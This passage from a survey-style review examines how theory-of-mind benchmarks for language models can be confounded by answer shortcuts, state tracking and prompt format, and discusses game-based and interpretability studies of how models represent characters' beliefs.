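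Answer options can also distract models from the story. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did much better on Hi-ToM without the 15 answer options. When given the options, the models tended to look for the most plausible one instead of working through the events. The effect was reversed on FANToM, so test-makers can't assume that multiple choice always has the same effect.

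### Words that give away the answer

A model may also be able to identify the right option by its wording. For ToMATO, Shinoda and colleagues had pairs of language models play characters in a conversation and write a private thought before each remark. A question asks what a character thinks, wants or feels at some point in the conversation, and the right option is the thought the model wrote at that point.

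To look for telltale words, they counted how often each word appeared in a correct option. With four options, a word that reveals nothing should be in the correct one a quarter of the time. If it appears in k correct options out of n, its score is

z = (k/n − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 marks the word as suspicious. For a word that appears in 100 options, this means 34 or more correct ones, or 16 or fewer. The share of suspicious words was 1.16% in ToMATO, 3.34% in SocialIQa, 4.49% in FANToM and 6.04% in ToMBench.

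ToMATO's low figure comes from how Shinoda and colleagues chose the incorrect answer options. They used the same character's thoughts from other points in the conversation, so the correct answer to one question is an incorrect option for others. A word such as "worried" that appears in many correct answers will therefore appear in many incorrect ones too. When people write incorrect options specifically for a question, they tend to make them shorter or blander than the correct one.

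The percentages are less useful for comparing tests. Up to about one word in twenty can pass the cut-off by chance, so the figures for FANToM and ToMBench could be largely noise. The percentages also don't show how much a model could gain from the suspicious words. FANToM's phrase "does not provide" adds only three words to the list, but it determines the answer to every factual question in which it appears.

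Shinoda and colleagues therefore also tested a simple strategy on ToMATO, always choosing the option that shares the most words with the question. It got 36.8% right, compared with 25% for guessing and 87.3% for people. On false beliefs about what somebody knows, it got 46%, while Llama 3 8B got only 28%. Word overlap isn't enough to solve ToMATO, but if a small model scored 40% on the false-belief questions about knowledge, that would not be evidence of theory of mind.

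### Questions that everyone in the story would answer alike

Even without shortcuts, a question about a belief may not require reasoning about differing points of view. If Anne, Beth and Charles all know that the apple is in the box, someone who has followed the plot can say where Beth will look without considering what Beth believes. Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if its answer depends on which character it is about. Most randomly generated stories contain no such questions.

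One would expect the other questions to be easier. In the stories that ExploreToM's search had selected, they were harder:

| Model | Characters' answers differ | All characters' answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45% | 26% |

Sclar and colleagues conclude that models are bad at basic state tracking. GPT-4o's accuracy on the two kinds of questions differed most in stories about people who move objects between containers and rooms, at 58% and 9%. In one group of stories that also included conversations, it got 76% of both kinds right.

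Getachew and Saparov found the opposite with StorySim. In their main comparison, Bob, Charlie and Alice meet in one room, and Alice then goes somewhere else. Charlie later meets her again without Bob, and she moves on alone. The belief question is "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The matching world question is where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. Both have the same answer, but the world question doesn't mention what anybody thinks. A third version replaces the people with objects that somebody moves.

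GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models answered questions about 100 stories of 100 events each, and every model did better on the world questions. The paper's abstract says "most" models, perhaps because GPT-4 had trouble with first-order world questions when stories had few characters. The GPT and Qwen models did almost equally well whether the story was about people or objects. DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst overall and was much better with objects.

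### What could reconcile the two results

The way ExploreToM selects stories probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a model overlooks that the apple was moved from the drawer to the box, and answers "the drawer" whichever of three characters the question is about. If all three know about the move, the model gets every question wrong. If one of them missed it, the model gets one question right by luck. Because the search selects for the lowest accuracy, it favors the story in which all three know. Questions about facts that everyone knows will then look especially hard in the selected stories, even if they are no harder in ordinary ones.

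Attributing false beliefs too readily could have the same effect. When asked where a character such as Beth will look, some models answer as if the character must be mistaken, as GPT-4 did with transparent containers. Such a model would fail exactly the questions on which every character is right, even if it tracked the apple's movements perfectly. In that case the 37% would reflect a mistake about beliefs, not poor state tracking.

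StorySim's comparison is biased in the other direction. The world question directs the model to the moment when the three people were together. To answer the belief question, the model has to identify that moment itself. That step is legitimately part of what the test is meant to measure, but it also means the world question is easier both because it mentions no beliefs and because it contains a hint.

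Getachew and Saparov go further and call performance on the world questions an upper bound on performance on the belief questions. The average scores fit this claim, but some of GPT-5.4's individual answers don't. It got 19 of the 100 world questions wrong but answered the matching belief question correctly in 10 of those cases. The Qwen models never did this. GPT-5.4 may have been guessing, or it may have reached some belief answers without needing the answer to the matching world question.

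To find out which explanation is right, researchers could take random stories not selected by a search and ask three questions about the same object: where it is, where a character will look for it when everyone agrees on its location, and where a character will look when they don't. A model that fails even the first question has lost track of the object, while one that fails only the second is probably attributing false beliefs to characters who have none. ExploreToM's generator can already produce all three questions.

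### Naming the place where people met

Wrong answers can also show where a model's reasoning went wrong. Apart from replies that gave no answer, the most common error was to name the first place where the characters were together, which Getachew and Saparov call the first common location error. For example, if Bob and Alice met in room 4 and Bob then saw her leave for room 3, a model making this error would answer "room 4". Getachew and Saparov had expected models to name Alice's last location, because it is the most recent in the story and naming it would show that the model had ignored what Bob saw, but they found no such tendency.

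GPT-4 made this error at a roughly constant rate, however long Alice waited before her unseen move. On second-order questions, OpenAI's o3-mini made the error far more often than GPT-4 or R1 and had the lowest accuracy of any model, although it had been the most accurate on first-order questions.

A model that answers "room 4" has found the right meeting but hasn't accounted for the move that followed it. This could be a state-tracking error, if the model overlooked the move, or a belief error, if it forgot StorySim's rule that people in the same place see where others go. Without that rule, the room where Bob last saw her would be a sensible guess.

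Every model scored lowest on a task about goals. In one story, Frank goes from room 2 to the hallway and then to room 4, and Bob makes the same moves a little later. The question is whom Bob is trying to follow. Averaged over four tasks, o3-mini scored highest, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored higher than GPT-5.4.

### Handing the record-keeping to a program

Yi and colleagues tested the role of state tracking by having a program do the tracking. Their method, PDDL-MIND, uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which programmers describe actions by what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. They defined a fixed set of seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. The program also records which objects each person has seen and which remarks they have heard.

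In this method, a language model first translates the opening of the story into a formal starting state. It then translates the rest into a list of actions, so that "Mary walks to the kitchen" becomes a move by Mary to the kitchen. Ordinary code goes through the list, skips any action that is impossible at that point, and computes the state after each of the others. Finally, the language model gets this sequence of states and answers the question.

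Yi and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the method. The table shows GPT-4o's scores.

| What GPT-4o worked from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, with step-by-step reasoning | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| Formal actions, under rules it wrote itself | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| Formal actions, under the fixed rules | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Formal actions and the computed states | 88.3% | 88.8% |
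| (People) | 82.5% | 93.5% |

These are very large gains for a method that leaves the model unchanged. GPT-4o's score on FANToM rose from 45.3% to 78.5%. But most of the improvement came from translating the story into actions, before the code had computed any states. That step accounts for 16 of the 27 points gained on MMToM-QA and 38 of the 47 on MuMa-ToM. GPT-4o apparently had more difficulty extracting the relevant events from the text than keeping track of their consequences.

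The gain also depends on the type of question. On MMToM-QA's belief questions, GPT-4o scored 85.3% from the story alone and 91.0% with the full method. On its goal questions, which ask what a person is trying to get, the score rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. (GPT-4o's average without the method, 61.4%, seems to give more weight to the goal questions. With equal weights it would be about 64%, so the total gain would be three points smaller.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't improve on the belief questions, going from 93.3% to 92.7%. But on MuMa-ToM, where several people act and talk, GPT-4o's belief score rose from 57.8% to 88.7%.

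This complicates the advice in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, which recommends questions about intentions because they require more than tracking. The audit found no shortcuts in MMToM-QA or MuMa-ToM, and GPT-4o still had to infer a person's goal because a list of states doesn't contain it. But it could usually do so once the events were in order, and most of its failures on those questions came from the earlier step of ordering them.

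Yi and colleagues then read 40 of the full method's failures, 20 from each of these two tests. In 13, the program's record was wrong or incomplete. In one, the model had listed a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of an object, so the program never recorded that David had opened it. In the other 27, the record was correct, but GPT-4o reasoned badly about beliefs or about what would have happened otherwise. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there, but GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

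Reasoning errors thus make up two thirds of the remaining errors, though with only 40 cases, this figure has a margin of about 15 points either way. The full method gets only about 12% of questions wrong, so it makes reasoning errors despite a correct record on roughly 8% of questions. If all the errors that the method removed were record-keeping errors, reasoning would account for about a fifth of GPT-4o's original mistakes on MMToM-QA and an eighth on MuMa-ToM.

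### Is record-keeping part of understanding others?

Yi and colleagues take this to mean that such tests mainly penalise unreliable parsing and state tracking, and that the missing ability is "bookkeeping rather than inference". The program that changed the results supports their interpretation, because it does not represent minds at all. It applies seven rules, and similar code could track parcels in a warehouse. A model that fails because it loses track of a cabinet's location has not made a mistake about other people.

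The other view is that keeping records of what happened and who saw it is a large part of understanding others. Sclar and colleagues point out that tracking what people believe about the world requires tracking the world, and Getachew and Saparov treat theory of mind as an extension of this skill. In Maxi's story, someone who has noted that the chocolate moved and that Maxi didn't see it has little left to infer about where he will look.

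PDDL-MIND's program records who has seen and heard what, as well as where things are, which is a problem for the bookkeeping view. Many questions in FANToM ask who knows about something that came up while a character was away, and a list of who heard each remark is nearly enough to answer them. False-belief tests were designed to measure the ability to work out what someone has had the chance to learn. Yi and colleagues count this work as state tracking, so they understate how much of the task is belief reasoning.

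The two kinds of record should therefore be treated differently. Losing track of an object is a general weakness that would also show up in stories without people, while losing track of who saw it move is a failure to follow somebody's point of view, even if a few lines of code can keep that record. Yi and colleagues' experiments don't separate the two, but another version of the method could, if the program supplied locations but not what each person had seen and heard. If GPT-4o still scored close to 88%, the bookkeeping view would be largely right. If it fell back to just under 80%, its score without any computed states, the program would have helped mainly by supplying the characters' points of view.

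### What to run before releasing a test

The search for rules should come first, since it needs only a language model, some short programs and the answers the generator already has. Test-makers should report the best rule's accuracy on belief questions separately from its accuracy on questions of fact, and calculate its joint score on matched pairs. If a rule does well, they can change the generator. In the stapler example, naming the characters in random order would be enough. They can also balance the answers against a known rule by discarding surplus stories, as ToMi's generator does with story types. They then have to repeat the search, because removing one pattern can create another.

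Trying the word count and the overlap strategy on a multiple-choice test takes minutes. Running a few models with and without the options shows whether the options change the result. Plotting accuracy against question depth is also useful, both for existing models and for a small model trained on a sample of the items. If the trained model is more accurate on fourth-order questions than on first-order ones, it has almost certainly learned a rule that doesn't require reasoning about beliefs.

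Test-makers should also count how many belief questions have answers that differ between characters, and report scores on those separately. Each story should include factual questions whose wording doesn't point to the decisive event. Test-makers should get these results from random stories, even if the published test uses selected ones.

A method like PDDL-MIND takes more work to run because somebody has to write the actions and their effects, but a test-maker whose generator simulates events already has most of that code. Yi and colleagues suggest comparing models' scores with and without the computed states, then reading the remaining failures. If few remain, the test mostly measures parsing and tracking. To make it measure more, they propose stories in which the same verb has different consequences or the consequences depend on background knowledge. For example, someone who hides a letter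 wants others not to find it, and a rule for moving objects would miss that intention.

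## From test scores to claims about social reasoning

Suppose a model answers both the true-belief and the false-belief version correctly in 95% of newly generated pairs, people agree with the answer key, and a search for shortcuts has found none. We could then reasonably conclude that the model's answers depend on what the characters had the chance to learn, at least in stories from that generator. Researchers often want to say more, for example that the model works out beliefs as people do, that it also understands desires and jokes, or that it would take a real person's beliefs into account when it acts. Each of these claims needs separate evidence. Psychologists treat this as a matter of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is named after.

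### Same answers or same computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the disagreement about models comes from confusing whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it reaches them by the same computation. Some researchers use "theory of mind" in a still stronger sense, which requires the computation to use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions and to work backward from an action to infer a belief.

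They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which a child or animal with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

Most studies that credit models with theory of mind compare the models' answers with people's, while most that deny it use altered stories to show that the computation differs. Both can be right, because a model can match people's answers through a different computation. Hu and colleagues favour studying the computation because nobody could test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They praise BigToM for varying what a character sees, wants and believes while keeping the causal principle fixed.

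Psychologists do not agree on what people compute when they reason about other minds. Hu and colleagues mention rival accounts, in which people imagine what they would do in the other person's place or read mental states directly from visible cues. Until this is settled, no test can establish that a model computes beliefs as people do. Researchers can still test whether the model's computation also works in stories that differ from the ones it has seen.

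A correct answer may also come from general knowledge. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. A generator can rule this out by swapping the two places in half the stories.

A model's failures can also be misleading. Ullman had assumed that people would find his altered stories trivial, but Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse after such changes, though not as badly as the models. A story about a transparent bag requires some physical reasoning as well as reasoning about beliefs. Putting a scene into words can also add hints. A sentence saying that Sam cannot smell what is in the bag suggests that smell matters, whereas a child watching puppets gets no such hint. Hu and colleagues recommend listing these extra demands and adding a control for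 each, which is easy to do with a generator.

### What the tests demand and what they leave out

Psychologists raised similar objections before there were language models to test. In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) argue that passing the task requires other abilities besides theory of mind, and that the task tests only part of what theory of mind involves.

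For the first point, they cite tasks that resemble the Sally–Anne test but involve no beliefs. In one, somebody photographs a scene and then changes it, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. In another, a marble sits in a box behind a screen. The experimenter puts a second marble in a copy of the box in front of the screen, moves that marble to a basket, and asks where the marble behind the screen is. Three-year-olds fail both tasks, so their trouble with the Sally–Anne test may come from having to set aside what they can see or know, whether or not a belief is involved. Older autistic children pass both tasks but still fail the false-belief test, so their difficulty seems to concern beliefs.

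Test-makers could easily generate a version of the photograph task for models. In the stapler story, someone might print an inventory of the office before Omar moves the stapler, and the question would be where the printout lists the stapler. A model that failed this question as often as the belief question would have a general problem with outdated information.

To support their second point, Bloom and German describe a study by O'Neill in which two-year-olds needed a parent's help to get a toy from a high shelf. The children named the toy and pointed to it more often if the parent had not seen where it went. Children of this age fail false-belief tests, yet they adjust their behaviour to what someone else knows. They also pretend, follow another person's gaze and recognise unfinished actions as attempts. Generated tests mostly leave these abilities out, and a perfect score on false-belief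 questions is little evidence of them.

### The case for the tests

Bloom and German did not want to abolish the false-belief task. They point out that passing it is informative, though failing it may reveal little about what a child understands, and that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. This is partly because neither could have read about Maxi and Sally. A language model could have, so we learn more from its success if the stories are new and have controls. Each control rules out one way to score well without tracking beliefs. With enough controls, the remaining explanations are no simpler than the claim that the model keeps track of what characters know.

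Psychologists also lack direct access to a child's computations. They still disagree about whether four-year-olds who pass false-belief tests have a concept of belief or are using a rule about people whose view was interrupted. If we rejected every behavioural test of a model because the model might be using some unknown trick, we would have to reject most of developmental psychology for the same reason.

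The same score supports a broader conclusion about a person than about a model. We know from experience that people who can say where Sally will look generally also consider what others believe when they lie, teach or arrange to meet. A model might have one of these abilities without the others, so researchers have to test each one separately.

### Stating a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* makes one such comparison. Its stories describe everyday situations in which one person lacks some information. Some questions ask directly about the person's mental state, and others require using it to predict what the person will do or judge what they did. In Noor's case, one could ask whether she knows about the almond milk, whether she will serve the latte, and whether it was reasonable of her to serve it. The leading models of 2024 did much better on the direct questions than on the applied ones,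 and their results varied greatly between types of situation. A test that asks only what characters believe would not have revealed this weakness.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, go further and call most theory-of-mind tests for language models broken. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They measure the first by how often predictions are wrong and the second by regret, the reward a player misses by not giving the best response:

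regret = Σ (r* − r)

Here, r* is the reward that the best response to this partner would earn in a given round, r is the reward the player got, and the sum is over all rounds.

Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response wins every round, while choosing at random averages 0 points, so its regret (the shortfall from the best response) is 1 point per round.

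| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played hardly better than chance. Playing each move equally often is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it makes no sense against one that has played rock fifty times in a row.

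Rock-paper-scissors suits this purpose because no single strategy works well against every opponent. Paper beats someone who always plays rock, ties with someone who always plays paper and loses to someone who always plays scissors, giving a regret of 0, 1 or 2 per round, respectively. In many story tests, by contrast, the respondent never has to treat one character differently from another.

The experiment is weaker as evidence about theory of mind. To predict another "rock" after a long run of them, a model only has to continue a pattern. The counting program did this too, and it adapted far better than any of the language models, although it represents nothing about its opponent except past moves. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by the problem it solves and don't require a model of anyone's mind. By that definition, a program can have functional theory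 of mind in the same way that the robot passes the mirror test. The result does show that a model can make a correct prediction and then fail to use it, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a knowing-doing gap. The models tested are from 2023, however, and newer ones play such games much better.

### Fitting cognitive models to games

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used more demanding opponents. It compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models in two repeated games, then fitted cognitive models to the choices. A cognitive model is a formula that predicts a player's next move from the game so far, assuming the player reasons in a particular way. The formula that best predicts the choices, after a penalty for complexity, is the best description of the player's strategy.

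In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. A player who learns only from rewards repeats the choices that earned them. A player with first-order beliefs estimates how often the employer inspects. One with second-order beliefs also considers that shirking now will lead the employer to expect more shirking. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that used second-order reasoning.

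GPT-5 did about as well as people, with an average payoff of 0.53 compared with their 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second-order formula best described both. But when the researchers used the fitted formulas to simulate new games, the simulations reproduced how often people changed their choice from one round to the next (48% simulated, 46% observed), but not how often GPT-5 did (43% simulated, 53% observed). The best available formula therefore left out something about how GPT-5 played.

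In rock-paper-scissors, the opponents reasoned at three levels of depth. GPT-5 did better than people at every level, and it improved as the opponents became more sophisticated, whereas people did slightly worse. People's choices best fit a formula in which the player keeps revising an estimate of how deeply the opponent reasons. The best fit for GPT-5 was a formula with layers of reasoning about the opponent but no such running estimate. However, the first formula fit GPT-5's choices equally well before the penalty for complexity, so the difference is only modest evidence that GPT-5 reasons differently from people.

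Among the other models, using a strategy similar to people's did not always bring similar success. DeepSeek's rock-paper-scissors choices fitted the same formula as people's, but it scored well below them. In the inspection game, asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before each move made the second-order formula the best description of its play, but its predictions were right less than half the time. A good fit to a second-order formula therefore does not mean that the player has understood its opponent.

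The same instruction raised GPT-4.1's payoff to the human level and changed the best description of its behavior from learning by reward to second-order belief. Researchers studying how a model reasons about others therefore need to specify the prompt as well as the model.

People and models also played under different conditions. In each round, the models saw a record of the previous ten, while people had to remember them and choose within three or four seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have strengthened the comparison. The record may explain much of GPT-5's lead in rock-paper-scissors.

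### Making characters believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, in which GPT-5 outscored people, reverses the usual story question. The respondent gets a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else, and must achieve it by sending characters into and out of rooms, moving objects or changing their condition. A belief tracker adapted from ExploreToM checks whether the goal is met. In the corresponding question-answering version, the respondent reads a finished story that achieves the goal and answers a question about each part of it.

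Of the 600 tasks, 440 involve a false belief, and the published counts for these make it possible to compare the two versions.

| Model | All questions right | Goal achieved by acting | Goal achieved when all questions were right | Goal achieved when a question was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
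| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

GPT-5 would have ranked last of these four models on the question version, yet it was by far the best at acting. The other three were at least somewhat more likely to miss the goal when they answered the question wrong, but for GPT-5 this made little difference. A knowing-doing gap can't explain this pattern, because GPT-5 often acted successfully when its answers suggested that it lacked the necessary knowledge.

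The study suggests that training models to act as agents may have helped GPT-5 with this format. The two versions may also differ in difficulty. In the question version, the model has to follow a story that a program wrote, but in the action version it can choose a short, simple route to the same goal.

The study also describes GPT-5 as less robust than people because its success rate varied more between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, but the evidence is weak. The standard deviation across the five settings was about five percentage points for GPT-5 and one point for people. With 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about four points at GPT-5's success rate. The figure for people is so low that it probably reflects some luck. The people were also a selected group, since anyone who failed either of two simple practice tasks could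 not take part, and they dragged objects on a screen while the models worked from text. According to the study, its results do not show whether models and people use similar processes.

### Knowing what one has missed

A belief tracker treats every character alike, but a respondent who takes part in the events must also track what it has missed itself. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested this with a game in which players watch objects go into and out of containers and sometimes leave the room. At the end, a player has to name the contents of one container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the respondent can ask another player, tell another player or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, so telling a teammate is worthwhile only if the teammate would otherwise be wrong, and asking is worthwhile only if the respondent's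 own information may be out of date.

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. The people did well on every part of the game. When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest did as well as people at judging what others knew, but no model did much better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every part.

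Two controls help locate the problem in models that had to answer immediately. The table shows average results for models that had succeeded on at least part of the game.

| What the model had to judge | Chose the right action | Chose the right action from a list of who knew what | Answered a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a teammate knew of changes made in the teammate's absence | 89% | 98% | 95% |
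| Whether a teammate's belief was true or false | 64% | 97% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |
| Whether it might have missed a change itself | 53% | 92% | 62% |

The models could usually choose the right action when given a list of what each player knew, and they could say what a teammate falsely believed, but they had trouble doing both at once. Ackerman concludes that they do not keep track of what each player knows in a form they can reason with. The 95% is better evidence than the 99.7%, because it covers both teammates who knew and those who did not, while the 99.7% has no true-belief items for comparison.

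Another result suggests that the newer models track what each player knows. Adding irrelevant events to the story had little consistent effect on their scores, but adding changes in what players knew lowered them. A model that relied on superficial cues would more likely have scored lower when extra events of any kind were added.

The models' failure to recognise their own ignorance may partly reflect the conventions of the stories they learned from. In ordinary stories, and in most false-belief tests, nothing has moved unless the text mentions it. In this game, the player has to suspect a change that the text doesn't mention. This is explicit in the rules, which people understood, but a model that has learned from millions of stories may well still assume that nothing has moved.

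### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Behavioural tests don't show how a model arrives at its answers. With open models, researchers can investigate this by intervening on the computation. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two stories, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

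Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this mainly with Llama-3-70B in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. A second story puts Carla first and changes the drinks, so that her cup contains tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last word before the answer from the model's run on the second story into its run on the first.

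When Prakash and colleagues copied the activations from a late layer (after the 56th), the model answered "tea", so it had already retrieved the drink by then. When they copied them from a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This is because the model holds only a pointer to the first drink mentioned at this stage. That drink was the right answer in the second story, but in the first story it is the beer. They call this a lookback, because the model uses the pointer to retrieve information from an earlier word. Memorised answers to whole stories would not explain why the model said "beer".

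In these stories neither character sees what the other does, so the lookback may be a general way of recording who did what with which object. The stories test belief more clearly when the researchers add sentences about who can see whom. If Bob can't see Carla, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes is in her cup. When the researchers copied in the activations for these sentences from a story in which he can see her, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses another lookback to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows, but they could not determine exactly what information it fetches.

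*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, from July 2026, examined how models keep a belief apart from the facts. Its texts are even simpler: Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. The researchers searched models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for small parts of the activations that control the answer, and found two kinds.

The first part holds the colour. Copying it from a text with another colour changed the model's answer about Anna's belief to that colour. It was also 87% to 95% as effective, depending on the model, at controlling answers about the real cup, so it does not by itself mark anything as a belief.

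The second kind acts at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reports. When the researchers copied it from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a third colour, a model that would have given the cup's real colour instead gave the colour Anna believed it to be. It never gave the third colour, so the copying had transferred the choice between belief and reality but not a colour. Copying a separate part switched the answer from the believed colour to the real one. Removing the belief part from OLMo-2-7B, without copying in anything else, lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

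The study also varied how the text conveyed the belief. When the text mentioned only which of two painters an observer had seen, switching the painters changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what made almost no difference. The models evidently inferred the belief from what the observer saw when the text didn't state it.

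These experiments are better evidence than test scores that some models compute beliefs systematically, and they are evidence against the view that models only recognise familiar stories. They don't show that models compute beliefs as people do, since nobody has comparable measurements from people. They also test only reasoning from what a character saw, or was said to believe, to an answer about that belief. Neither study tested reasoning from actions back to beliefs, which BigToM's backward items require and which Hu and colleagues include in their description of theory-like reasoning.

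There are good reasons to doubt that the mechanisms carry over to richer stories. Both studies used a handful of templates with short, regular sentences, because comparing two runs word by word requires almost identical texts. Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories the model had answered correctly, 80 per experiment, so their account doesn't explain why it fails. They found the same mechanism in two other models, but when they added a third character and sentences about who could see whom, none of the three models answered consistently well, so there was no reliable performance to explain.

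They also tried some of the interventions on BigToM. In a story like Noor's, copying in a pointer from an unrelated story changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", as they had predicted. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories are too irregular for the full set of experiments. The pointer seemed to have the same function as before, but the model stored it in a substantially different part of its activations, so knowing where to find it in the simple stories would not necessarily help someone find it in Noor's.
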